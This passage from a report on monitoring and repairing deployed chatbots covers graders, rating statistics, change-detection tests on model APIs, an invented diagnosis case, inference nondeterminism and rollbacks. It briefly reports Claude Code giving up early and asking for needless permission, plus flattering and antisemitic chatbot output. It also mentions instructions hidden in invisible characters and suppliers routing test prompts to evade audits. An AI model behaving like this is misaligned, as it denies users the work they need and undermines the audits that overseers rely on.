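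An automated grader is a model that scores other models' replies. It can judge meaning, but its errors can outnumber the faults it finds. Suppose a grader catches 80% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If 0.1% of replies are faulty, it flags about 2.08% of all replies, and only one in 26 of those is faulty. The operator can still watch for a rise in the share of replies flagged, as long as nobody changes the grader at the same time. A grader may also share the chatbot's weaknesses, such as a bias towards flattery, particularly if both come from the same supplier.

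### What ratings can show

Thumbs-down ratings can reveal faults that no automatic check was designed to catch, because users decide what counts as bad. But people also press the button when a correct answer annoys them, so the operator has to look for a change in the rate of thumbs-down ratings. The number of ratings needed to detect a change depends mainly on which replies the operator compares.

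The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that, among replies that users rate, 2% of normal ones and 20% of faulty ones get a thumbs-down. The number of rated replies needed in each of two groups is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' thumbs-down rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the test raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing is wrong. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

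Anthropic reported faulty-request shares of 0.8% and 16% for its routing fault in August 2025. If users give a thumbs-down to 2% of normal replies and 20% of faulty ones, a fault affecting 0.8% of replies raises the overall thumbs-down rate only from 2% to 2.144%.

| Comparison | Thumbs-down rates | Rated replies per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after, fault in 0.8% of requests | 2% and 2.144% | about 153,600 |
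| All traffic before and after, fault in 16% of requests | 2% and 4.88% | about 625 |
| Healthy servers and faulty servers | 2% and 20% | about 44 |

The last comparison needs so few ratings because it doesn't dilute the faulty replies with healthy ones. The operator still has to wait for 44 ratings from the faulty servers. If those servers handle 0.8% of traffic, the operator will have collected about 5,500 ratings in total by then, compared with 307,200 for both groups in the first comparison.

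Suppose users rate one reply in 1,000. An app with a million replies a day would get 1,000 ratings a day. It would need about 154 days to fill each group in the first comparison, but less than six days to compare the servers. A service with 4 billion replies a day would collect 153,600 ratings in about 55 minutes. It would need about two days to detect a faulty version released to a 1% canary, where the comparison group is much larger than the canary.

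Even a huge service cannot solve the problem just by collecting more ratings. If a news event attracts new users and the normal thumbs-down rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, that change is larger than the one caused by the fault. More ratings would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading rise. Operators can largely avoid this by comparing servers over the same hours, because the new users reach healthy and faulty servers alike. To do this, they must have recorded which server, model version and prompt produced each reply.

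The operator does not know beforehand which group is faulty, so it has to test many of them, and each test can raise a false alarm. With 100 healthy groups and independent tests at 5% significance, it should expect five false alarms and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, to 0.05% here, reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5% but raises the number of ratings needed from each group from 44 to about 104. Repeating the tests every hour multiplies false alarms in the same way.

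The real numbers would be somewhat higher. The formula is inaccurate when a group contains only one or two thumbs-down ratings, as a healthy group of 44 usually would. It also treats ratings as independent, but one angry user may press the button ten times, and with sticky routing, that user's requests may all go to the same faulty server.

### Why engineers cannot simply read the chats

Ratings can point to a group of servers as the source of a problem, but an engineer usually needs to read some of the replies to learn what the problem is. Privacy rules often prevent this unless the user has submitted the conversation as feedback. The rules are reasonable, since people discuss their health, money and relationships with chatbots.

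Transcripts that users report can reveal patterns that a count of thumbs-down ratings cannot. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described an example on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He had read five transcripts reported by one user. The user's software had requested high reasoning effort every time, so the lower default did not cause the errors. But the model, which decides how much to reason at each turn, had written no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages. The turns with extensive reasoning were correct. Five transcripts from one person don't establish how common this pattern was.

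The conversations that users submit are not typical. Someone may be willing to send in failed code but not a chat about a divorce, so faults in intimate conversations probably stay hidden longer. Software can count signs of trouble in those chats without an engineer reading them, but only signs that somebody has defined beforehand. Anthropic said it would develop tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

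### Complaints in public

Social media posts can reveal a striking fault within minutes or hours. People readily share screenshots of gibberish, Nazi slogans or a mysterious Story, and on X anyone can read Grok's public replies. A slight decline in quality is harder to show in a screenshot, and users may never complain about a wrong answer that sounds right.

Public complaints are a poor measure of how common a fault is, since one viral post can multiply them. People may also start to notice old weaknesses as they use a chatbot more. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* mentions this explanation for complaints about GPT-4 in 2023.

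Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, gave Anthropic more evidence in 2026 when she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The sessions contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are requests by the model to take actions such as reading a file or running a test. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that Claude had started editing code before researching it and that it reasoned less deeply.

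The average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, which cites a report by The Register. Laurenzo's team also used a program that intervened when Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission. TechRadar reports that these interventions rose from zero in early March to around ten a day.

Anthropic's account indirectly confirms some of this. It lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, and Claw Times dates the first interventions to 8 March, so the timing fits if Laurenzo's team used the default. The caching bug, which began on 26 March, could explain later forgetfulness and repetition. But Laurenzo dated the decline to around February, before any of the three changes Anthropic described. InfoQ says the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic gave, but that the company's account does not verify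 every claim.

Anthropic disputed one point. An update in February had hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen. In *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, a Hacker News discussion of the audit, Cherny wrote that this affected only the display, not the reasoning. If he is right, figures that depend on visible reasoning could exaggerate the decline. The drop in code reads would be unaffected because it is based on what Claude did.

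The audit covers one team with unusually demanding work, so its figures don't show how Claude Code behaved for everyone. Its strength is the team's detailed records of similar work over several months, which few users of a social app have. Even programmers may miss a decline if they don't watch the tool work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that quality drops were obvious in interactive use but stayed "silent until 3 tasks downstream" in automated work.

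### Detecting a supplier's silent changes

A supplier may change its model, servers or safety filter without telling the app companies that buy from it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine suppliers on how well they disclose such changes, and the average was 16.4 out of 37 points. None published enough for outsiders, including app companies, to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated for safety. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage independent tests.

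Early attempts to measure changes from outside relied on benchmarks. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month and, for some, every day. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5's improved.

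Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the study had tested only primes. Its own test of 500 composite numbers found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always "composite", so neither was doing the calculation. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the figures above come from that revision. The critics' test left out composites with small factors, which are easier to recognise, and this may explain part of the remaining disagreement.

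The critics made a similar point about program code. The first version of the study counted code as a failure if it would not run directly, even when the only problem was extra text around it. The critics concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but saw no evidence that its underlying abilities had declined. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse. The distinction between behaviour and ability may matter little to an app company, because extra text can break an app that expects only code.

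More recent methods test only whether the replies still come from the same probability distribution, without judging their quality. Many use a permutation test. The tester collects replies from two periods and measures how much the two groups differ, then mixes the replies, splits them at random into two new groups and measures again. The tester repeats the random split several thousand times. If only 1% of the splits produce a difference at least as large as the original one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

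*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared replies from commercial services with those from a reference copy of the model each claimed to run. It flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (the addresses through which programs reach a model) for less than $1 per audit. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of text that a model generates at different times, and can also detect that a service has started mixing in replies from another model.

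Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made continuous checks much cheaper. They send the single letter "x" and request a single token in reply, together with the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods:

S = (1/m) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the first and second periods, and m is the number of tokens observed. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, checking one endpoint every hour with this test would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method in *Model Equality Testing* and $332 for an algebra benchmark. The cheap test was also better at detecting small changes the researchers made to open models, including a single step of further training.

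The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record to confirm most of the changes, so they set a high threshold for reporting one. The method also needs log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach provided them.

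*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only its replies. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely output. Such ties are fairly common, partly because computers round the scores. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes answers with one token and sometimes with the other, but even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of them appears.

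Each check sends each of five such prompts three times. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same token all three times for one prompt, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so for all five (0.25⁵). Over 23 days, the team found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the supplier Together AI had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

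These 15 requests would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault in its early weeks. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong servers, the chance that any of the 15 would is only 11%, and one odd reply would hardly change the average. Sticky routing could also keep a tester on healthy servers throughout. The method works much better for changes that affect every request.

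*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects changes in a model's behavior by sending 800 short requests per check. It combines the evidence from successive checks using a method that accounts for repeated testing. In trials on the researchers' own server, the system detected a new model, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next hourly check, but it took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. On commercial services, nearly every check of one supplier's copy of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm, while the copy run by the model's developer remained stable.

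Frequent alarms may reflect constantly changing servers rather than a new model. OpenAI labels the server configuration behind a reply with a code. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected this code 69,600 times by sending the same prompt with the same settings for two months. They got between 37 and 223 different codes per model name, even for names that were supposed to refer to one fixed version. A test that treated every new configuration as a new model would raise alarms constantly.

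A dishonest supplier could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test designed to make this evasion harder. The test ranks each reply from the service among replies from a trusted copy of the model, and if the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Because the test needs a trusted copy, it works mainly for open models. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit of 24 reseller endpoints offering well-known models, in which 45.8% failed an identity check. In one case, requests for GPT-5 went to the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

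All these tests work best on a supplier's programming interface, where the tester can fix the prompt and sometimes the temperature. A consumer app adds its own instructions, memory and routing, so its users can rarely run the tests. The app's company can, but an alarm shows only that something has changed. Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the supplier Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe contacting four suppliers, of which two did not reply and two declined to give details.

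## How a fault is traced to its cause

An alarm or a wave of complaints shows that a chatbot has got worse, but the same symptom can have many causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that unexpected output in incidents at Microsoft could come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, software bugs or misuse by a customer. Faulty GPUs, for instance, could produce gibberish, and in 2024 a software bug made ChatGPT do the same.

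Engineers narrow the search in stages. They collect examples, try to reproduce the fault, compare affected users with unaffected ones, check what changed when the fault began, and replace one part of the system at a time. Once they have a suspected cause, they remove it to see whether the fault disappears, then restore it in a test to see whether the fault returns.

### A complaint from start to finish

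Suppose users of a messaging app complain that "the bot answers in the wrong language since Tuesday". They write in Portuguese and get replies in English. (The case and all its numbers are invented.)

The engineers collect 50 complaints and look up the record of each request, which contains the time, the model version, the prompt version, the server and the length of the conversation. Forty of the 50 complaints concern replies from a new model version. The supplier had switched most of the app's traffic to that version at 8 a.m. on Tuesday.

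An engineer tries to reproduce the fault by typing Portuguese questions into a test copy of the app, but all 200 replies are in Portuguese. She then replays 20 complete conversations that users submitted with their complaints, five times each, and 30 of the 100 replies are in English. The fault evidently depends on something in the context that a new conversation lacks.

Next, the team compares groups. Software detects the language of Tuesday's messages and replies, so nobody has to read private chats:

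| Model version | Length of conversation | Replies checked | Replies in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Up to 20 messages | 8,000 | 16 (0.2%) |
| New | More than 20 messages | 2,000 | 600 (30%) |
| Old | Up to 20 messages | 2,000 | 4 (0.2%) |
| Old | More than 20 messages | 500 | 150 (30%) |

The failure rate depends on the length of the conversation, not on the model. The new model produced 80% of the complaints because it handled 80% of the traffic, and the old model failed at the same rate.

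The timing also rules out the new model as the cause. Hourly counts show that English replies became common at about 10 p.m. on Monday, ten hours before the supplier switched to it. Users said the fault began on Tuesday because most of them were asleep on Monday night. The change log shows that the app company had released a batch of 16 code changes at 9:50 p.m. on Monday.

The engineers now replay the same conversations and swap one layer at a time:

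| Part replaced in the replay | Replies in English |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 100 |
| Old model instead of the new one | 29 of 100 |
| Previous system prompt | 32 of 100 |
| Full conversation instead of a summary | 0 of 100 |

In conversations of more than 20 messages, the app has a small model summarise the oldest ones to save computing power. The fault is in these summaries, but the engineers still have to find out which of the 16 changes caused it. They use bisection, which halves the number of possible causes with each test. A version with only the first eight changes works, so the fault must be among the last eight. A version with the first 12 changes fails, one with the first ten works, and one with the first 11 fails, so the eleventh change is responsible. Even 1,000 changes would take only about ten tests.

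In the eleventh change, a programmer had shortened the instruction for writing summaries and deleted the words "in the language of the conversation". The summaries then came out in English, and the chatbot sometimes replied in English instead of the user's language.

When the engineers restore the deleted words, the replay produces no English replies. But they also had to restart the servers, which alone could have fixed the fault. They therefore delete the same words from Sunday's working version on a test server. English replies reappear in 31 of 100 cases, so the deletion is enough to cause the fault.

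Bisection works well here because the fault is frequent. If each reply from a faulty version has a 30% chance of being in English, the chance that none of 20 replies is in English is less than 0.1%. A fault that appeared in one reply in 1,000 would require thousands of replies per test, and one wrong result would send the search into the wrong half. The method also requires every earlier version of the code, prompts and settings, and an app company seldom has its supplier's earlier versions.

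Real investigations don't always have such a good log of changes. In 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect users' complaints to its recent changes. It could narrow the search more quickly in 2026, when it immediately confirmed that the servers running the models were unaffected.

### Why identical requests can get different replies

Sampling is the most obvious obstacle to reproducing a fault, since a replay may draw different tokens from the same probabilities. Engineers can avoid this by setting the temperature to zero, or by recording the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, and replaying the request with it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a seed for SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers. The same request with the same seed gets the same reply at any temperature,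 as long as the model computes the same probabilities.

Often it does not, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum of a research post with the same title, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In ordinary arithmetic both results would be 0.1. But a computer that keeps about 16 significant digits cannot store 10²⁰ + 0.1, which needs 22, so it rounds the sum to 10²⁰ and loses the 0.1. A language model adds thousands of numbers to compute each score, but its rounding errors are usually far smaller.

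Replies vary mainly because the server's load changes, which changes the batch size, according to passages Willison (2025) quotes from a post by Horace He and colleagues. The post appeared on 10 September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Many programmers had assumed that replies varied because a GPU's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. According to the post, however, computing a token usually involves no operation in which parallel calculations add to the same number in whatever order they finish. The effect of changing load also occurs on ordinary processors and TPUs.

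Kernels divide long sums into parts, often differently for different batch sizes. Suppose a user asks when a shop closes, and two tokens, "at" and "around", have almost equal scores. At 3 a.m. the server processes the request alone, and "at" scores 5.0001 while "around" scores 5.0000. At noon it processes 60 requests together, adds the numbers in a different order, and "around" scores higher. Even at temperature zero, the reply now begins differently, and everything after that token may differ too. The user cannot control this, because it depends on how many other people are writing at the same moment.

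A model's output can vary when its batches change. LMSYS tested this on Qwen3-8B, with 50 trials per test. One test produced 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every test in deterministic mode produced only one.

The deterministic mode uses batch-invariant kernels, which He's team developed. *CoRun*, a 2026 paper on a related method, defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of the other requests in the batch and its position among them. The kernels achieve this by always dividing sums the same way, even when another way would be faster.

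Measurements of how much determinism slows a system vary widely. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines' post, and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed determinism forced its whole batch through the slower kernels, cutting the server's output by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay for its own system, with all software versions fixed. The tests used different systems and measured different things, so the figures do not show which method adds the least overhead. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding every batch to the same shape, so that many fast kernels can stay unchanged.

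Deterministic modes are not always deterministic either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, in four configurations. They varied the batches, divided prompts into different pieces, reused stored calculations, and compared the scores a model computed while writing a text with those it computed when reading the same text back. On Llama 3.1, three of the four configurations passed every comparison, but in the fourth, the scores from writing and reading back matched in only 3 of 384 cases. On Gemma 3, all four failed some comparisons of every kind.

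Because the researchers compared every bit of the scores, many of these mismatches may never change a word of the output. Their program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but was slower than the normal modes of both other programs. Qin and colleagues point out that without determinism, whether an operator can reproduce a request depends on the load and stored calculations at the time.

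A deterministic replay helps engineers find faults in the prompt or context, because any difference in the output then comes from what they changed. It can mislead them when the fault is in the kernels, since the replay may use different kernels from the original run. Anthropic's approximate top-k bug, for example, appeared only at certain batch sizes. To find such a bug, engineers have to recreate the original configuration and batch size, filling the batch with dummy requests if necessary.

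### Comparing probabilities, prompts and training replies

When engineers suspect the serving stack, they can run the same prompt on two implementations of a model, such as the live servers and a slower version they trust. Comparing the probabilities each assigns to the next word can reveal faults that comparing the text would miss. If the trusted version gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and the live one gives it 0.70, both will write "Paris" at temperature zero, even though the gap clearly shows a fault.

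To compare a whole reply, engineers feed both implementations the same tokens, one after another. Otherwise the implementations would continue different texts after their first disagreement, and the later probabilities would not be comparable. Engineers also need to know how much two correct implementations normally differ. In the reading-back test by Qin and colleagues, vLLM's normal mode matched exactly in only 53 of 384 cases on Llama 3.1, so an alarm at every tiny difference would be useless.

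Once engineers have found a suspicious difference, they try to reproduce it in the smallest possible program. This removes hundreds of irrelevant parts and gives them something to show whoever made the faulty component. On 11 August 2025, Anthropic added such a program to its code to demonstrate the rounding mismatch that caused the lost tokens of December 2024. The program showed that the mismatch was expected behaviour rather than a compiler bug.

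To find which line of a system prompt causes a fault, engineers remove one line at a time and repeat the tests, a method called ablation. xAI did this with Grok, and Anthropic did it with Claude Code. Ablation works well if one line alone causes the fault, but lines can also interact. If two lines both demand very short answers, removing either one may change nothing, so both appear harmless. If a fault requires two lines together, removing either one fixes it, and the engineers may blame whichever they tried first. Testing every pair would catch both problems, but a prompt with 40 lines has 780 pairs.

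To trace a fault that arose in training, engineers can compare the scores of training replies with and without the symptom, as OpenAI did in its goblin audit. The replies should answer the same task. A request for a fantasy story may both invite goblins and earn high scores for playfulness, so comparing stories with tax advice could suggest that the reward favoured goblins even if it did not. Even comparing replies to the same task cannot prove the cause, because those with goblins may also be funnier in other ways. To prove it, a supplier would have to train the model again without the suspected reward, which is much more expensive than removing a line from a prompt.

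### When several faults overlap

Overlapping faults, like those in both of Anthropic's investigations, are harder to diagnose. Suppose 1% of replies are bad, of which 0.6 percentage points come from a routing fault, 0.3 from a fault that inserts foreign characters and 0.1 from a memory fault. Fixing the foreign characters lowers the total only from 1% to 0.7%. By the formula used above for thumbs-down ratings, engineers would need to check about 14,700 replies from before the fix and as many from after it to detect the improvement reliably. If they count only replies with foreign characters, the rate falls from 0.3% to zero, and about 2,600 replies in each group are enough. Sorting complaints by symptom before looking for a cause can save a lot of work.

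Undoing a suspected change can also mislead engineers when faults overlap. If two changes each cause replies in the wrong language, undoing one may leave many users with the same problem, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that that change was harmless. They can avoid this by adding each change separately to a version that predates both.

A repair can hide another fault or expose one. If an operator deletes foreign characters from replies before users see them, complaints stop, but the servers may still choose wrong English words. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround similarly hid the approximate top-k bug, and an unrelated display change later hid the caching bug in Claude Code. After each repair, engineers should therefore repeat the original comparison and check that no symptoms remain.

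### What studies of incidents find

Two studies of Microsoft's services give the most detailed figures on causes. Chen and colleagues analysed serious incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025.

| Cause, 2020–2024 | Share | Cause, April–June 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
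| Infrastructure, such as hardware and networks | 27.2% | Software that runs the models | 60% |
| Settings | 24.5% | Infrastructure | 20% |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% | Model settings | 16% |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% | Operations, such as faulty alerts | 4% |
| Errors by operating staff | 12.7% | | |

The two lists are hard to compare. About 40% of the incidents in the 60% category were timeouts, which Chen and colleagues would probably have classified as a symptom. Both teams also assigned each incident only one cause. Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that came first in the incident summary, so their figures don't show overlapping causes. Chen's team included only incidents with a detailed analysis of the cause, which excludes any that nobody could explain.

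These figures are better evidence about why a service fails to answer than about why it answers badly, because most of the incidents were not the kind of glitch users notice in a chatbot's text. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the incidents in the earlier study. In the later one, only about five of the 156 incidents were classed as invalid output caused by wrong settings, while about 74% of all incidents involved a general server error.

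Chen and colleagues also found that generative AI incidents took 1.12 time units to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for other incidents. (Microsoft doesn't disclose the length of a unit.) People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. This probably slows diagnosis, because automatic alerts usually identify the failing service and often link to a troubleshooting guide, while users' complaints don't. Engineers passed 14.3% of human-reported incidents to another team, compared with about 9% of those detected by monitors.

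Neither study gives a typical diagnosis time in hours. Ranganathan and colleagues report only the time from the start of an incident to its mitigation. The slowest quarter of incidents took about 32 hours or more in April 2025 and 49 hours or more in May.

In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected reports up to August 2024 from the public status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Diagnosis, measured from the announcement of an investigation to the announcement that the operator had identified the problem, took an average of 39 minutes for ChatGPT, 81 for Claude and 24 for Character.AI.

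Some faults take much longer to trace. During a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, user reports began to rise at about 17:30. OpenAI announced its investigation at 17:56 and identified the problem at 20:39. It had a fix in place ten minutes later and declared the incident over at 20:56. Finding the cause took about 90% of the three hours between the announcement and the end of the incident.

The averages are probably unreliable, because operators often skip a stage in their reports. In Chu and colleagues' data, OpenAI marked the problem as identified in only 144 of 365 reports, and Anthropic in 45 of 141. An operator may also announce that it has identified a problem when it knows which part is failing but not why. Above all, the time is measured only from when the operator announces an investigation. For Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, that would have been more than three weeks after the first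 misdirected request.

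## Containing the damage and rolling back

Finding the cause of a fault can take weeks, and users keep getting bad replies until somebody acts. Operators therefore often start with a mitigation, which reduces the harm before anyone has found or removed the cause. One possible mitigation is a rollback, which returns the model, prompt, code or configuration to an earlier version. Sometimes the rollback is also the final repair.

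Chen and colleagues recorded how engineers ended serious incidents in Microsoft's AI services. The engineers used a rollback in 15.2% of cases and improvised in 22.4%, for instance by blocking a customer who had got around a limit. Another 19.7% ended without intervention. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code, because writing, testing and releasing a correction takes longer than other steps. These shares may differ for incidents in which a chatbot responds promptly but gives bad answers.

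### The tools, from quickest to slowest

The order below is approximate. Shutting down the whole chatbot can take only minutes, but it affects every user, so it comes after the narrower tools.

An operator can edit the system prompt within minutes, and the new text applies to the next reply. This works best for tone, length and unwanted topics. OpenAI edited the prompt the night before it began rolling back the flattering version of GPT-4o, and later added a line to stop Codex from mentioning goblins. A prompt edit can't fix calculation errors on the server, and it may change unrelated answers.

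Adding a filter takes somewhat longer, because someone has to write the rule and check what else it catches. Chen and colleagues describe one that Microsoft applied to users' requests. Some invisible characters still reach the model, so an attacker can hide instructions in text that someone else pastes into a chat. Engineers added code that deletes these characters and put it behind a feature flag. The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales use the same characters, so the filter probably turns a Scottish flag into a plain black one. A filter on replies is also limited because the model keeps producing the faulty text, and the filter catches only what its rule covers.

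If only some servers are faulty, the operator can send requests to the others. Anthropic did this in September 2025, when it rerouted short requests that had been going to servers meant for long ones. But the healthy servers need spare capacity. If ten groups of servers each run at 80% of capacity, removing two groups pushes the other eight to 100%, and replies slow down or fail. With sticky routing, the operator also has to move conversations already on the faulty servers.

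If operators can locate a fault but can't yet explain it, they can stop it by switching off the affected function. Google's *Practices*, part of a guide to running large services, recommends this as a temporary measure. Meta did this in 2026 with the Instagram assistant that sent password resets to strangers. Legitimate users also lose the function, and the method is fast only if engineers have already built a switch for it.

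Taking the chatbot offline stops all bad replies, whatever the cause, but it also stops the useful ones. xAI did this on X in July 2025. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond to incidents, notes that Microsoft withdrew its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that hallucinated, after three days. Few products probably depended on either model so soon after its release. The proposal warns that companies may hesitate longer when a model is part of many other products, because a shutdown can break those products and drive customers to competitors.

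Restoring the previous model removes a regression even if nobody knows what caused it. A rollback took OpenAI around 24 hours in April 2025. But users lose whatever the new version did better and get back the old version's faults, which in OpenAI's case included a milder form of flattery.

Retraining is the only one of these tools that changes what the model has learned, and it is by far the slowest. OpenAI's repair of the goblin habit, for example, came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Retraining can also introduce new habits.

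### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes only future replies, so someone has to find and delete anything the chatbot has already posted in public. On its own network, the operator can search for everything the chatbot's account published during the fault. In July 2025 xAI had to remove Grok's antisemitic posts as well as the instructions behind them. ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026) reports that when X limited Grok's image functions in January 2026, it also said it was removing child sexual abuse material and nudity and acting against users who broke its rules.

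Deleting a chatbot's posts doesn't remove screenshots, news articles or copies on other websites, which is why Grok 4 could later find the "MechaHitler" meme. Deletion can also destroy evidence, so the operator should first save a copy of the posts for its engineers and for anyone who wants to complain.

Private conversations need a similar clean-up. A faulty version may have saved a false note about a user, and the restored version will treat it as true. If an agent has sent a message or booked a room, the operator can only send a correction or pay for the cancellation.

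### Why a rollback is slow and can fail

Rolling back a large model can take hours because the new version usually takes over the chips that ran the old one. In a hypothetical example, an operator has 1,000 groups of chips and can spare 5% of them at a time. Each batch has to finish its current replies, load the old weights and pass a test. If that takes 40 minutes, the 20 batches take more than 13 hours. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took 24 hours, but the company gave no such breakdown. An operator could roll back faster by keeping the old version running in reserve for a week after each release, but it would have to pay for many expensive chips that mostly stand idle.

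A service that runs on several clouds must be fixed on each one. Anthropic's routing fix reached Amazon Bedrock two weeks after the company began releasing it. Fixing software on users' own devices can take even longer. Anthropic repaired two of the faults in Claude Code in versions 2.1.101 and 2.1.116, so people who did not update still had them. A phone app has the same problem unless the operator keeps the app's prompts and feature flags on its own servers.

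An app company may be unable to roll back because its supplier has withdrawn the earlier version. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but two versions stayed on Microsoft's Azure cloud until 31 March, according to Microsoft Learn, the company's technical help site. After that date, requests to them return errors. An app company that switched from one of these versions to a new model in March and discovered a serious fault in April could no longer switch back.

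Caches slow recovery because one model can't use the processed text that another has stored. After a rollback, the servers must reprocess every open conversation from the beginning, which adds work just when capacity is short. Some apps also store complete answers to common questions and keep serving the faulty ones until somebody clears the cache.

Conversations that are still open after a rollback can carry the fault into the restored model. If a chat already contains ten flattering replies, the restored model may well write another unless the user starts a new conversation.

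Other software or saved data may also depend on the new version. Suppose a release on Monday starts saving reminders in a new format, and the operator rolls it back on Thursday. The old version can't read the reminders people set in between, so those reminders don't go off. Engineers can prevent this by first releasing a version that reads both formats but still writes the old one, then switching to the new format once a rollback seems unlikely. A rollback also removes unrelated improvements that were part of the same release. In *Mitigate and roll back safely*, a lesson for programmers, Copes therefore prefers disabling one feature to undoing a release with ten unrelated changes.

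According to O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations*, far too many teams believe their rollbacks are safe and learn otherwise during an outage. Google Cloud advises engineers who haven't rolled back for a few weeks to do it for practice, then return to the new version if all goes well. If the rollback fails, they can investigate while the new version still works.

### The ChatGPT outage of 17 June 2024

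OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) describes a 2024 problem in the inference engine, the software that runs the model. OpenAI responded with a rollback, which unexpectedly disrupted a different part of ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's servers publish events, short records of what has happened, for other programs to use. To publish an event, the servers looked up the format for its type in a separate service. Because of the deployment and recent infrastructure changes, this service received an abnormally high number of requests and slowed down. The library that made the requests blocked, so a process waiting for an answer could do nothing else. More and more processes stalled, and users got error messages instead of replies. At one point, most requests failed.

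OpenAI released a new version with a fix, known as rolling forward, instead of completing the rollback. The error messages stopped, but engineers then noticed that many conversations that seemed to succeed had empty replies. Another recent code change had caused this, so OpenAI had to fix it and roll forward again.

The rollback failed because the format service and the library could not handle the load. Neither was involved in writing replies, so testing the old model alone would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI removed the blocking behaviour, added a cache to the format service and promised to make its test systems more like the live ones. It also promised faster rollbacks and a monitor for shortened replies, because a program that counts only errors misses empty replies that arrive without one.

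OpenAI gave two different time ranges for the outage. The notice that closed the incident that day put it between 11:20 a.m. and 1:55 p.m. Pacific time (OpenAI, 2024), but the later account put it between 11:39 a.m. and 2:02 p.m. The later account's times are exactly when OpenAI posted its first and last notices that day, so the closing notice's times are probably more accurate.

### How long repairs have taken

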